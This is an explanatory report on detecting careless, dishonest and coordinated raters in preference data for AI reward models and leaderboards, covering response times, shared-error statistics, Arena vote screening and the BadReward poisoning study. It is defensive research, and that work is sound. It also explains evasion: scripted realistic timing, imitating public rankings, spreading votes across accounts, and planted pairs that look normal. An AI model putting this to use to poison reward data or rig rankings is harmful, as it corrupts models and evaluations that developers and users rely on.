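A few trusted labels can make up for the lack of a reliable majority. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) studies a manager who wants to pick out the best items from a large collection when only a fraction f of the raters is reliable, and f may be well below half. The other raters can collude and know exactly how the reliable ones behave. They could, for example, imitate the reliable raters but shuffle which item receives which rating. The manager could not then tell from the ratings alone which group was reliable.

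Reliable raters roughly agree about which items are better, so they form one large group with similar ratings. If a fraction f of the raters are reliable, at most 1/f separate groups of that size can exist, so there are no more than five candidates when a fifth of the raters are reliable. The manager can choose between them by personally rating a few random items and keeping the group that matches best. Each rater sees only a few items, so two raters may have none in common, and the actual algorithm has to find the groups from the overall pattern of ratings.

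Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the work required of each person doesn't grow with the size of the crowd. The manager's work grows roughly as 1/ε², where ε (epsilon) is the acceptable loss of quality, and the number of ratings per rater grows as 1/(f³ε⁴), where f is the fraction of raters who are reliable. In the proof, halving f therefore multiplies each rater's work by eight, though they think the true requirement is probably lower. In practice, if only a very small minority were reliable, each person would have to give a lot of ratings.

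*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) extends the idea from ratings to learning in general. If half of a dataset is fake and differs from the real half only by a shift, no method can identify the real half. But a method can often produce a short list of answers that includes a good one, and a small verified sample is then enough to identify it. The number of verified examples needed grows only logarithmically with the length of the list.

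For the plain sign-flip problem, the list has two entries, a ranking and its reverse, so very few trusted labels are needed to choose between them. If a trusted expert agrees with the true ranking on 70% of pairs, the majority of 21 expert labels picks the wrong direction less than 3% of the time. Gold questions serve the same purpose. This is much less work than auditing individuals, because a few dozen labels can fix the direction for the whole crowd, and the raters' own labels then determine whether each rater tends to follow the true ranking or reverse it.

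Steinhardt and colleagues use a manager's trusted labels to find reliable raters, defined as those whose ratings rise and fall with the manager's. The method therefore finds raters who share the manager's standards. This is a limitation for preference data, because if two sincere groups of raters want different things from a chatbot, the method will select one group and treat the other the same way as saboteurs.

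### What one number does to dissenters and selective liars

A single α summarises a rater's behaviour across all pairs, so quite different raters can end up with similar values. The next table shows where α would settle for each imaginary rater under three assumptions: A is two points better on every pair, careful raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the steering rater and the attacker reverse their judgment on every pair they care about.

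| Rater | Pairs with a reversed preference | α |
|---|---|---|
| Careful rater | 0% | 1.00 |
| Targeted attacker | 5% | 0.84 |
| Steering rater | 10% | 0.71 |
| Dissenter | 20% | 0.49 |
| Careless rater (η = 0.4) | none, but flips a coin on 60% | 0.31 |
| Pure guesser | none, but flips a coin on all | 0 |
| Inverter | 100% | −1.00 |

Signed reliability identifies the inverter and reduces the careless rater's influence without eliminating it. But it ranks the raters in the same order as the agreement table did, with the attacker as more reliable than the dissenter. Worse, the attacker's high α also applies to the poisoned pairs, so their false labels get extra weight.

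Hosseini and colleagues simulated part-time saboteurs, who reversed their preference on each pair with a probability of 25% or 50% and otherwise answered reliably. The saboteur's learned α was near zero or mildly positive, so the sabotage couldn't be detected from it. At 50%, random reversals produce the same labels as guessing. TriTrust still learned the right ranking in every run, because three reliable raters outweighed the saboteur.

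Honest dissenters can also get a negative α. If most pairs in a dataset consist of a long answer and a short one, and most raters like the long one, a person who sincerely prefers short answers will disagree with the majority on most pairs and get a negative α. The method then reverses their labels, so each time they choose a short answer, the reward model counts it as support for the long one. Removing this rater would only have left their minority view out of the data. A developer should look at what a rater with a negative α has in common with others, or ask them about their choices, before letting a model flip their labels.

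The developer could instead estimate a separate α for each topic. The dissenter would then have an α near 1 on most topics and near −1 on the disputed ones. This would protect their ordinary labels and show the developer where the disagreement lies, but it would require enough labels per topic to estimate each value. The steering rater would show the same pattern, with a negative α wherever a rival of their favourite appears. The attacker's α would be negative on the chosen theme, if the developer thought to treat that theme as a separate topic.

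*Crowd-PrefRL* also tries to distinguish minority feedback from noise by grouping raters according to their apparent goals. This is sensible because a coherent minority's labels are far more predictable than a careless crowd's. But predictable labels aren't necessarily sincere. A voter who dislikes one company's models and a voter paid by a competitor to mark them down can leave identical labels, and both will agree with the majority about everything else.

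## Response times

Labels alone often fit several explanations, but a developer can also look at how long each label took. Labelling software can easily log these times without asking raters any extra questions. However, a fast answer can mean either that the pair was easy or that the rater didn't read it.

### Why close pairs take longer

Psychologists usually explain decision times with the *drift-diffusion model*, which treats a decision as a noisy running total of evidence. Evidence for response A pushes the total up and evidence for B pushes it down. The rater chooses A when the total reaches a threshold h, and B when it reaches −h. If A is much better, the total drifts quickly upwards. If the two responses are close in quality, the total fluctuates with little drift and takes longer to reach either threshold.

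Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a version that is equivalent to

P(rater chooses A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × h × ΔR))

average decision time = h × (2P − 1) / ΔR

where ΔR is the gap in score between the responses and P is the probability from the first line. When the gap is zero, the average time is h². The first line is the Bradley-Terry model again, with 2h in the place of the signed reliability α.

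The model predicts that a rater who chooses A 95% of the time takes 61% as long to decide as they would on a toss-up. This falls to 43% if they choose A 99% of the time, but is still 94% if they choose it 70% of the time. Decision times can therefore identify very clear pairs, but they hardly separate a mild preference from none.

The model also allows a rater to be inaccurate in two ways. A hasty rater sets a low threshold and stops too early. An inexpert rater has a normal threshold but extracts less evidence from the text. The table compares them on a pair that a careful rater gets right 95% of the time:

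| Rater | Threshold | Evidence from the text | Accuracy | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | normal | normal | 95% | 100% |
| Hasty | half | normal | 81% | 35% |
| Inexpert | normal | half | 81% | 139% |

The hasty rater and the inexpert rater make the same number of mistakes, so we can't tell them apart by their labels, but the inexpert rater takes four times as long. The difference matters because a bonus is likely to help only the hasty rater.

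### Adjusting for length and for the rater

The drift-diffusion model describes how people decide, but raters spend most of their time reading. In the relevance experiment described earlier, Hui and Berberich separated reading from the final choice by making workers click a button before the answer options appeared. Workers who had to pick one of two web pages took 34 seconds on average, including 1.8 seconds for the final choice. The middle half of the total times ranged from 18 to 41 seconds.

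If a toss-up takes two seconds to decide, the model predicts that a pair where raters prefer one response 95% of the time takes about 0.8 seconds less. That difference would be very hard to detect when total response times vary so much. The real difference may be larger, since raters presumably form much of their opinion while reading, but differences in text length could still easily hide it.

Response times also depend on the question format, so a time limit that suits one format may be wrong for another. Allowing ties cut the total time slightly, to 32 seconds, but lengthened the final choice to 2.1 seconds. Grading a single page took 24 seconds in total, with 2.6 seconds for the final choice.

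A developer can work out the shortest plausible reading time. Suppose a rater compares two 300-word responses to a 50-word prompt, and assume that nobody reads carefully at more than 600 words a minute. Reading all 650 words carefully then takes at least 65 seconds. A rater who answers after 8 seconds would have needed to read almost 5,000 words a minute, so they can't have read everything.

A rater who answers quickly may not have needed to read both responses in full. If one response names the wrong capital in its first sentence, a careful rater can stop there. The developer can check this by looking at the rater's fast answers to gold questions. A rater who gets ten out of ten right is almost certainly not guessing.

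Raters also read at different speeds. If Ana reads 400 words a minute and Ben reads 200, the same pair takes Ana about 98 seconds and Ben 195. A label after 100 seconds is normal for Ana but suspiciously fast for Ben. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this with a term for a person's usual speed in the formula that links response time to the gap in value.

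Comparing each rater's response times with that rater's own usual times can reveal someone who starts rushing late in the day, but it misses a rater who never reads anything, because that rater is always fast. Catching that rater requires a minimum response time that applies to everybody.

### A weak guide to preference strength

If raters label easy pairs faster, response times should help a reward model learn which preferences are strong. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on MultiPref, a dataset that has four raters per pair and records how long each annotation took. The method ranks a rater's labels from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to predict bigger score gaps for the faster ones. It compares times only within the same rater and among texts of similar length.

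The response times were nearly useless. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, the model trained with response times scored 47.2, about the same as one trained with random rankings (47.7). An ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained without preference strength scored 52.6. When Kaufmann and colleagues instead ranked pairs by how much the four raters agreed, the score rose to 55.6.

The correlations help explain this. Within a typical rater's labels, response time had a correlation of +0.47 with text length. The correlation between response time and agreement among the raters was only −0.05 across the whole dataset, −0.08 within a typical rater's labels, and −0.05 after also grouping texts by length. As the theory predicts, raters were slightly faster on pairs that people agreed about, but part of this small effect arose because longer texts took longer to read and divided raters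 more.

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that MultiPref's design may explain this result. Raters also had to say how strong their preference was, judge qualities such as truthfulness and justify their choices, and the recorded time covers all of this. A simpler task might give a clearer signal. Agreement between raters is also an imperfect measure of how strongly one person prefers a response, because a rater with a firm view may decide quickly on a pair that divides the others.

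When the researchers pooled response times across all raters without adjustment, the reward model did worse on held-out MultiPref pairs than it did with random rankings. They suggest that some habitually fast raters may have done poor work, which the method then treated as strong preferences. They don't test this, but it is the mistake one would expect from a method that takes every fast answer as a sign of an easy pair.

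### When speed counts as strength

Newer methods rely even more heavily on response times. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses them to estimate the average preference of anonymous raters who disagree. Suppose a third of raters prefer A by 3 points and the rest prefer B by 1 point. The average preference favours A by a third of a point, but with a threshold of 1, B wins 59% of the votes. Supporters of A decide in less than half the time, so response times provide the information about preference strength that the votes lack.

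Echenique and colleagues prove that, given enough data, their method finds the correct average preference even if each person contributes only one label. They tested it on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. Its estimates were slightly closer to the average of the participants' individual preferences than the standard method's were. They note that standard preference datasets don't yet record response times, so applying the method to AI responses will require new data.

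The proof assumes that all raters have the same threshold, and a hasty rater violates this assumption. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), which uses response times to adapt a reward model to different types of people, also gives everyone the same threshold. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between raters and over time.

Careless or dishonest raters could make these estimates much less reliable, because Echenique and colleagues' formula gives fast labels more weight. With a threshold of 1, a label made in a tenth of the average time for a toss-up gets about 58 times the weight of one made in exactly the average time. People who click at random would largely cancel out, though they would make the estimate much noisier, while a voter who always clicks quickly for one company's model would bias it. Anyone using such a method should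 first remove labels made too quickly for the rater to have read the text.

### Changed answers are often slow

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) found that people were slower on the choices they answered inconsistently. If haste had caused the inconsistency, those answers should have been fast. Participants read descriptions of two patients and chose which one should receive the only available kidney. They did this in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the choices recurred across sessions. The researchers analysed 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

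In the second study, people chose the same patient at least 99% of the time in the three easy cases and 86% to 88% of the time in the three controversial ones. The controversial cases also took longer, averaging 8.8 to 9.8 seconds compared with 7.5 to 7.8, as the drift-diffusion model predicts. Within each controversial case, answers that departed from a person's usual choice were slower:

| Controversial case | Usual choice, average time | Unusual choice, average time |
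|---|---|---|
| First | 10.0 seconds | 11.4 seconds |
| Second | 9.1 seconds | 13.7 seconds |
| Third | 9.1 seconds | 12.4 seconds |

This analysis was exploratory, and it pools people who found a case hard with people who found it easy. Those who found it hard would be slower and less consistent, which might explain the whole difference. That would still suggest that difficulty causes the inconsistency. *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2023) reports a similar pattern in two earlier datasets where people faced each decision twice. In choices between gambles, the median time was 2.36 seconds for choices that people later reversed and 1.40 seconds for those they repeated.

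When a rater fails a self-consistency check, a developer can look at the response times for the conflicting answers. Two slow answers suggest that the choice was close, while two answers that were too fast for the length of the text suggest that the rater wasn't reading it.

Boerstler and colleagues also tried the simplest form of speed screening, which is to discard every answer below a time limit:

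| Answers kept | Consistency, first study | Consistency, second study |
|---|---|---|
| All | 96.1% | 93.1% |
| 3 seconds or more | 95.9% | 93.0% |
| 6 seconds or more | 97.8% | 92.8% |
| 9 seconds or more | 97.6% | 92.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The median time in the second study was 6 seconds, so a limit of 6 seconds would discard up to half the answers for no measurable gain.

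The results suggest that a time limit adds little once other checks have removed the careless raters, but speed screening could still help without those checks. Boerstler and colleagues had recruited people with approval ratings of at least 98% and had dropped every session with a failed attention check, so few careless participants can have remained. Discarding fast answers also leaves a larger share of hard choices, which lowers consistency and could hide a small benefit.

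### Does lying take longer?

False labels may take longer to give than honest ones, because a liar has to remember the truth, hold it back and produce something else. In *Lying Takes Time*, Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues combined 114 laboratory studies with 3,307 participants and found that lies took about one standard deviation longer than truthful answers, which is a large effect. The effect was smaller, but still large, when participants were told to avoid detection. A separate analysis of 17 studies found that people could reduce the difference with countermeasures.

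The conditions in these experiments were unusually favourable. A computer timed each answer, and researchers compared each person's lies with the same person's truths. Two earlier meta-analyses of deception in interviews found differences of only 0.02 and 0.13 standard deviations. Suchotzki and colleagues think poor measurement may explain this, since researchers often used stopwatches, asked few questions and didn't press people to answer immediately. Preference labelling is closer to the interviews in that raters can take as long as they like, and they spend most of that time reading.

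Neither set of studies involved people comparing AI responses, so applying the results to strategic or adversarial raters is guesswork. Different kinds of dishonesty might have opposite effects on response times. An inverter who works out the better response and then picks the other one has an extra step, though it should become easier after a few hundred pairs. A steering rater who recognises a rival's style and marks it down doesn't need to judge the responses, and could be faster than an honest rater. Slow answers on one subject may only mean that the rater finds it difficult.

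People can also change their timing when they know that somebody is watching it. In Konovalov and Krajbich's bargaining experiments, buyers took longer to reject good offers, and sellers who saw the hesitation made smaller price cuts. Buyers rejected offers faster once they knew that sellers could see their timing, but their times still reflected how good the offers were, so they only partly hid their preferences. *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information* found similar delays on eBay, where buyers and sellers took hours longer to accept bad offers and to reject good ones.

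Those buyers had a harder task than a careless rater does, because deciding faster means stopping with less evidence, which causes mistakes. A careless rater can look diligent just by waiting longer before answering.

### What a rater can hide by waiting

| Timing pattern | What it suggests | Another explanation | How to hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many labels below the minimum reading time | Clicking without reading | One response was obviously worse from the start | Wait before clicking |
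| Times that don't rise with text length | Not reading, or a script with a fixed delay | The texts were all of similar length | Wait longer on longer texts |
| Slow, conflicting answers to a repeated pair | A close call | The rater was interrupted | Not needed, since it looks innocent |
| Slower labels on one subject or company | Very little | Unfamiliar or difficult material | Practise, or follow a simple rule |

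One account's response times are poor evidence that a person is behind it, because a programmer can easily give a script realistic timing. A script that waits exactly 70 seconds before every vote would be easy to spot, since human times vary and tend to rise with the length of the text. But Kaufmann and colleagues generated artificial response times for their simulations with a drift-diffusion model, and an attacker could do the same, using a reward model to decide which pairs should look difficult. Bursts of votes from many accounts may still reveal coordination.

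A minimum response time is easy to satisfy, but it can still be useful because it reduces the reward for skipping. Suppose a rater earns a fixed amount per label and a careful reading takes 100 seconds. Reading 100 pairs properly takes 167 minutes. The careless rater from the earlier tables reads 40 of them and clicks through the other 60 in 3 seconds each, finishing in 70 minutes. If the software won't accept an answer before 65 seconds, the same work takes 132 minutes, so skipping saves 35 minutes instead of 97.

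This assumes that the rater sits and waits. Someone doing another job in a second browser window loses very little, and a script loses nothing. The rule also delays honest raters when a pair is obvious, so flagging fast labels for review is probably better than blocking them.

More detailed records are harder to fake than a delay. Jiang and colleagues used an eye tracker to measure how long each of 30 people looked at each feature of competing mobile phone contracts. Such a record could help show whether a rater was reading or only waiting, but few companies could give every rater an eye tracker, and volunteers on a public website would have little reason to use one.

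## Clusters of raters and clusters of suspicious labels

A programmer can give one account realistic response times, and a careful liar can pass gold questions and repeated questions. Patterns that appear only across many accounts or many labels are harder to hide. A developer can check which topics a rater's errors fall on and whether other raters make the same errors. Here, an "error" is any label against the majority on a clear pair, including honest dissent.

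### Where the errors fall

| Explanation | Where the errors fall | Do other raters make the same errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Random carelessness | Evenly across topics | Only by chance |
| Fatigue | Late in a session, perhaps favouring short responses | Yes, if tiredness affects others the same way |
| Saving effort | Long or difficult pairs | Sometimes, because people skip the same pairs |
| Steering | Pairs that involve the favourite or a rival | Those with the same interest do |
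| Targeted attack | Pairs on the chosen theme | The attacker's other accounts do |
| Honest dissent | Topics or styles on which tastes differ | Those with the same view do |

Suppose a rater labels 1,000 clear pairs, of which 50 are about medicines. The careless rater from the earlier tables makes about 300 errors, about 15 of them on medicines. An attacker who targets medicines makes up to 50 errors, all on that topic, whereas 50 errors spread at random would include only two or three about medicines. The attacker's overall accuracy of at least 95% looks excellent, but a breakdown by topic shows that the errors are concentrated on medicines.

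The developer rarely knows which theme to check. If they check 200 topics with a 1% false alarm rate on each, an innocent rater sets off two alarms on average. The theme may also be a brand name or a phrase that cuts across the developer's topics. Honest dissenters' errors are concentrated too, so a narrow cluster of errors is good evidence against random carelessness but doesn't distinguish dissent from steering or attack.

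### Errors that two accounts share

If two raters make errors independently, the chance that both are wrong on the same pair is the product of their error rates. Two careless raters who are each wrong on 30% of clear pairs should therefore both be wrong on 9% of them (0.3 × 0.3).

Now suppose two accounts with the same 30% error rate share an error on 25% of pairs. If they have 100 clear pairs in common, we would expect about 9 shared errors, and usually between 3 and 15. Independent raters would share 25 or more about twice in a million tries. The *error correlation* puts this on a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. For two raters with the same error rate e, it is

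error correlation = (share of pairs on which both are wrong − e²) / (e × (1 − e))

The correlation between these two accounts' errors is (0.25 − 0.09) / 0.21, or 0.76. When the first account is wrong, the second is wrong 83% of the time, compared with 30% if their errors were independent. The second account could produce this result by copying 76% of the first one's labels and judging the rest independently.

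The match is much stronger evidence if the developer already suspected those two accounts for another reason than if it turned up in a search of all pairs. A team of 1,000 raters contains 499,500 pairs of accounts, so if all the raters were this careless, about one innocent pair would share 25 errors by chance. The accounts also need enough work in common. If two independent careless raters labeled only ten of the same comparisons, they would share three or more errors about 5% of the time.

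Some innocent habits also produce shared errors. Suppose both careless raters click the left-hand button whenever they aren't reading, and the software shows everyone the same layout. Each is still wrong on 30% of pairs, but both are now wrong on 18%, because they make errors only when the better response is on the right. Randomising the layout separately for each rater brings the shared errors back down to 9%.

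Differences in difficulty have a similar effect. If careless raters are wrong on 10% of the easier pairs and 50% of the harder ones, and half the pairs are of each kind, two independent raters share an error on 13% of pairs. The developer can allow for this by using the crowd's error rate on each pair instead of one overall rate. Difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a shared-error rate of 25%, because people would have to be wrong 83% of the time on about a third of the pairs, and pairs that most people get wrong wouldn't count as clear.

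A third innocent, or at least less sinister, explanation is that both raters passed their work to the same chatbot. They would then share its errors without ever having been in contact.

### Comparing a voter with ordinary voters

People on Arena write their own prompts, so two voters hardly ever judge the same responses and the platform can't count their shared errors. It can still check whether a voter's choices between models resemble everyone else's. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) worked with the platform's developers on such a test in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. The attacker in their study recognises a chosen model's responses, as Zhao and colleagues did, and votes to raise or lower its rank.

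The platform first uses past votes to estimate how likely an ordinary user would have been to cast each of the voter's n votes. It multiplies these probabilities to get the likelihood L, and then calculates

T = −2 × ln(L)

Unlikely votes make T large. The platform simulates many ordinary users who cast the same number of votes as the voter, and flags the voter if fewer than 1% of the simulated users have a T at least as high. The false alarm rate is therefore about 1%, provided that innocent voters behave like the simulated ones.

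Huang and colleagues measure the test by how many malicious votes an account can cast before the platform detects it. That number depends heavily on how the attacker votes. To illustrate, suppose every comparison has a stronger and a weaker model, and ordinary users vote for the weaker one 25% of the time. The next table shows roughly how many votes the test would need for a 90% chance of flagging different people:

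| Voter | Share of votes for the weaker model | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50 |
| Sincere, with a minority taste | 40% | 120 |
| Ordinary, but always votes for one weak model that appears in 5% of their comparisons | 29% | 1,800 |
| Ordinary, but always votes for the strongest model | below 25% | no number is enough |

The test misses the last voter because it flags only votes that are too unlikely, and a vote for the strongest model is never surprising. It flags the sincere voter long before it flags the person promoting a weak model.

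In the study's simulations, the test could identify an attacker who voted at random whenever the chosen model was absent, but an attacker who followed the public ranking on those comparisons easily avoided detection. The test seems to have caught the first attacker mostly because of the random votes, which an apathetic visitor would also cast. A flag from this test therefore shows that a voter is unusual, but it is only weak evidence that they are malicious.

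Most voters also cast few votes, which limits what the test can detect. The study's voting records contain 1,670,250 votes from 477,322 users, an average of about 3.5 each. In the example above, three votes in a row for the weaker model have a probability of 1.6%, so the test cannot flag anyone with only three votes at the 1% level.

Among frequent voters, the problem is false accusations. If the platform tests 10,000 frequent voters and 20 are attackers, a test that catches all 20 also flags about 100 innocent people. Only one flagged voter in six is an attacker, and the proportion would be lower with a realistic test, which would miss some attackers.

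### Hiding the baseline

An attacker can imitate ordinary voters because the leaderboard shows what they prefer. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest adding random noise to the ratings before publishing them. Someone who copies the published ratings will then deviate slightly from real users, and the platform, which knows both versions, can calculate

Λ = P(these votes if the voter follows the altered ratings) / P(these votes if the voter follows the true ratings)

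This is the likelihood ratio from the start of this report, and no other test with the same false alarm rate detects more of these attackers. In the simulations, more noise improved detection but moved models further from their true ranks.

I suspect that adding noise to the published ratings would distort a leaderboard as close as the current one too much. Suppose the noise makes one of two equal models appear to win 55% of the time. That is a difference of about 35 rating points, nearly the whole gap between first and 22nd place in November 2026. Telling an imitator from an ordinary voter on such comparisons would take about 1,300 votes. The noise would also make the leaderboard less open, since anyone who refitted the ratings on the released votes would notice that the published ones didn't match.

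The platform has relied more on making accounts harder to create and votes harder to cast. When the study appeared, the platform was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test that tries to tell people from bots, to its existing bot filters, vote limits and check for malicious users. It also said it knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. This is only mildly reassuring, because it would also be unaware of a well-disguised attempt.

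Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, explains how the platform lists models, samples pairs and shares data, but not how it screens voters. Some secrecy is sensible because a published test is easier to evade, but outsiders then can't judge how well the screening works or how many sincere voters it excludes. Arena also needs to update the screening regularly. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, image comparisons made in Arena's agent mode have counted towards the image leaderboard since 26 October 2026. People who use an agent may well vote differently from people in an ordinary chat, so a baseline built from older votes could make them look suspicious.

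### Many accounts with few votes each

Per-account limits push an attacker towards using more accounts. Huang and colleagues write the cost of an attack as

cost = (N / m, rounded up) × cost per account + N × cost per action + cost of recognising the model

where N is the number of actions (votes or prompts) and m is the most that one account can take without getting caught. With no defences, one account is enough and the total is about $440, nearly all of it for recognising the model. In one simulation, raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes. If each account can safely cast 50 votes, that requires 63 accounts, and if each can cast only 10, it requires 313.

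In the same simulation, the attacker needed about 206,000 prompts, because the chosen model appeared in only a small share of comparisons and the attacker didn't vote on the rest. An account that submits 66 prompts per vote, and votes almost only when one model is present, has a distinctive record. But many honest visitors also chat without voting, and attackers can vote on the other comparisons. When the researchers simulated an attacker who did so, the number of prompts needed hardly changed.

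Three hundred accounts with ten votes each can all pass a test that examines voters individually, but their combined support for one model would be unmistakable if the platform knew which accounts belonged together. The platform needs to group accounts by something other than their votes, such as when they registered or which internet addresses they used, and only then look at how each group voted. If 10,000 honest people each judge a model five times against equally good rivals, about 310 of them will vote for it every time by chance. Grouping those 310 because they voted alike would therefore give no evidence that they had coordinated.

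A sudden rush of votes for one model can also have an innocent cause. New models attract curious visitors, and platforms often show them more to collect votes. When Zhao and colleagues submitted 100 prompts to the live site in October 2024, a fifth of the responses came from two related models that launched two days later.

### Honest minorities cluster too

People who share a language, culture or political outlook often disagree with the majority on the same pairs. For example, if most of a team's raters of Portuguese text come from Portugal and a few come from Brazil, the Brazilians may consistently mark down responses that sound European to them. They will then all look inaccurate in the same way.

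Dissenters who share a minority view can have more strongly correlated errors than the suspicious accounts above. If two dissenters hold the same minority view on 20% of clear pairs, they share an error on all of that 20%, compared with 4% by chance. Their error correlation is (0.20 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 1, so a rule that removed every pair of accounts with a correlation above 0.7 would remove both.

Pairs of about equally good answers, on topics outside the disputed subject, can help distinguish raters who share a background from accounts that coordinate. Two Brazilians have little reason to agree on which of two good explanations of photosynthesis is better. If their similar backgrounds lead them to agree on 60% of such pairs, they would agree on 45 or more out of 50 only about three times in a million. Two accounts that copy from each other, or run the same script, could easily do so. Clear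 pairs, which are usually recommended for checking raters, don't work for this test because all careful people agree on them, whether or not they copy.

However, near-identical labels show only that they have a common source. Two raters who rely on the same chatbot would also match on close pairs, although their motive is to save effort. Conversely, if a company asked 50 real employees to vote for its model and otherwise vote as they like, their labels on unrelated close pairs would be as varied as anyone's.

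Shared timing and account origin provide evidence from outside the labels. Fifty accounts that registered within an hour of each other and are always active in the same ten minutes probably have something in common, but that may be a teacher who assigned the site as a class exercise, or a post on a Brazilian forum. Paid raters often work the same shift in the same office and share an internet address. Arena's own check has this difficulty because it identifies voters by internet address, as Zhao and colleagues note. A whole university can share one address, and a determined attacker can use many.

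Repeated coincidences are more informative than a single one. Social networks face the same problem with fake likes and follows. In 2014, Qiang Cao and colleagues described SynchroTrap, a system they deployed at Facebook and Instagram to detect groups of accounts that take similar actions at about the same time over a sustained period. A class exercise might produce one burst of activity, but the same students are unlikely to return together every night for a month and judge the same few models.

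The breadth of the disagreement is another clue. The Brazilian raters should object to European phrasing in recipes, letters and medical advice, whichever company's model wrote it. A coordinated group promoting one product has no reason to depart from the majority on comparisons that don't involve that product. But some sincere views are also narrow, such as a dislike of one model's habit of flattering the user, so a narrow target is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the raters are insincere.

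A developer can also limit the influence of clusters without deciding whether they are honest. Community Notes, the system on X in which volunteers write and rate corrections to posts, predicts each rating with roughly this formula:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm estimates the viewpoints from the pattern of ratings. If only one side likes a note, the last term explains most of its support and the helpfulness score stays low. A note scores well when people who usually disagree both rate it as helpful. So a coordinated group that always backs one side gains little from its size, even if no one has identified it as manipulative.

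The same approach, applied to preference labels, would favour responses that appeal across groups. Honest raters in a minority would keep their accounts and pay, but they wouldn't get a model suited to their tastes. That may be acceptable for a general chatbot, but it would defeat the purpose if the developer had recruited Brazilians to learn how a Brazilian chatbot should write. The approach also offers little protection against attackers who have built up rating records that place them in different groups.

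### Why a corrupt label need not look unusual

A developer who can't link labels to raters can only examine the labels one at a time. The usual method is to look for outliers, items that differ sharply from the rest of the data.

On a close pair, however, honest raters choose each response about half the time, so a false label is no more surprising than a true one. Suppose a dataset contains 5,000 labels on clear pairs and 5,000 on close pairs. Honest raters label the clear pairs against the majority 5% of the time, and an attacker has falsified 100 of the labels on close pairs. A filter that removes every label with a probability below 10% discards about 250 honest slips and dissenting views from the clear pairs and keeps all 100 false labels.

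*The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a study of image-generating models known as BadReward, examines a harder case, in which the labels are honest but the attacker has tampered with the items that people compare. The planted pairs looked ordinary to people but taught the reward model to associate a phrase in the prompt with an unwanted feature of the image. When planted pairs made up 2% of the training data, the image models produced the unwanted feature in up to 97% of test images for prompts containing the phrase, although one of the six associations largely failed on one of the two models.

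To check that the labels would be honest, the researchers showed 120 of the planted pairs to three people each, without telling them what the pairs were for. The annotators chose the response the attacker wanted in 92% of pairs, because it was the better picture, and flagged only one pair as strange. Relabelling the data would therefore leave nearly all the planted labels unchanged. Every rater test described so far would also correctly clear these annotators. The developer needs to investigate whoever supplied the images instead.

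Duan and colleagues then tried six statistical detectors on the planted pairs and a set of clean ones. Two look for unusual images. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image is from the average, allowing for the spread of the data, and an isolation forest measures how easily a few random cuts separate an image from the rest. The other four use a reward model trained on clean data and flag pairs where the winning image gets a low score or barely beats the loser. As before, an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

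| What the detector examines | AUROC | Planted pairs caught at a 1% false alarm rate | Caught at a 5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning image, Mahalanobis distance | 0.808 | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Winning image, isolation forest | 0.417 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Difference between the images, Mahalanobis distance | 0.529 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Difference between the images, isolation forest | 0.389 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
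| Reward score of the winning image | 0.657 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Gap in reward between the images | 0.670 | 1.1% | 4.5% |

The two reward-based detectors, with AUROCs of 0.657 and 0.670, caught at most 8.6% of the planted pairs at a 5% false alarm rate, where random guessing would have caught 5%. The best of the six detectors caught 23.8%, but even this may overstate how well it detects planted pairs. The researchers point out that the planted images came from a different generator than the clean ones, so the detector may partly have recognised the generator's style.

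Both isolation forests did worse than guessing, so the planted pairs looked more typical than the clean ones. This makes sense, because real preference data is full of odd prompts, poor images and debatable choices, whereas the attacker had picked good images that fitted the prompt and were clearly better than the alternatives. A filter that keeps only tidy, high-margin pairs would favour the planted ones.

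Suppose a developer applies the best detector to 50,000 pairs, of which 1,000 are planted. At a 5% false alarm rate, it flags 238 planted pairs and 2,450 clean ones, so over 90% of the flagged pairs are clean. Removing them all would reduce the planted share only from 2% to about 1.6%. That might achieve very little, because in a related experiment, in which the attacker also controlled the labels, the average bias in the reward model's scores was largest when planted pairs made up 1.5% of the data.

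These percentages may not carry over to text, because an image is easier to change unnoticed than a sentence, and text detectors examine different features. But the results were poor because an attacker who can choose which pairs to corrupt will choose ones that look normal, and that applies to text too.

Ordinary quality checks on the finished model don't help much either. After the attack, two standard scores for image quality and fit to the prompt changed by less than 1% on general prompts and fell by 3% to 6% on prompts related to the attack. A developer who tests a random sample of prompts will mostly see the smaller change. Output filters worked only when they already covered the problem. One safety filter cut the share of images with unwanted blood from 62% to 4%, but it rejected three quarters of all images. Neither of the two filters tested made much difference to the other unwanted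 features, such as baldness in pictures of chief executives, because these aren't unsafe in themselves.

Planted pairs have to resemble one another in some way, since they all teach the same association. A developer who records where each pair came from could train a reward model with and without one supplier's pairs and compare the two models' scores across many prompts. If the scores change sharply for prompts with one phrase and hardly at all elsewhere, that supplier's pairs are worth inspecting. This test requires a lot of extra training, and an attacker who supplies pairs under several names would weaken the signal. The test would also flag an honest specialist, such as the only supplier of medical questions in Portuguese, because removing that supplier's pairs would change the scores on those questions and few others.

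## Testing whether labels follow the rater's interests

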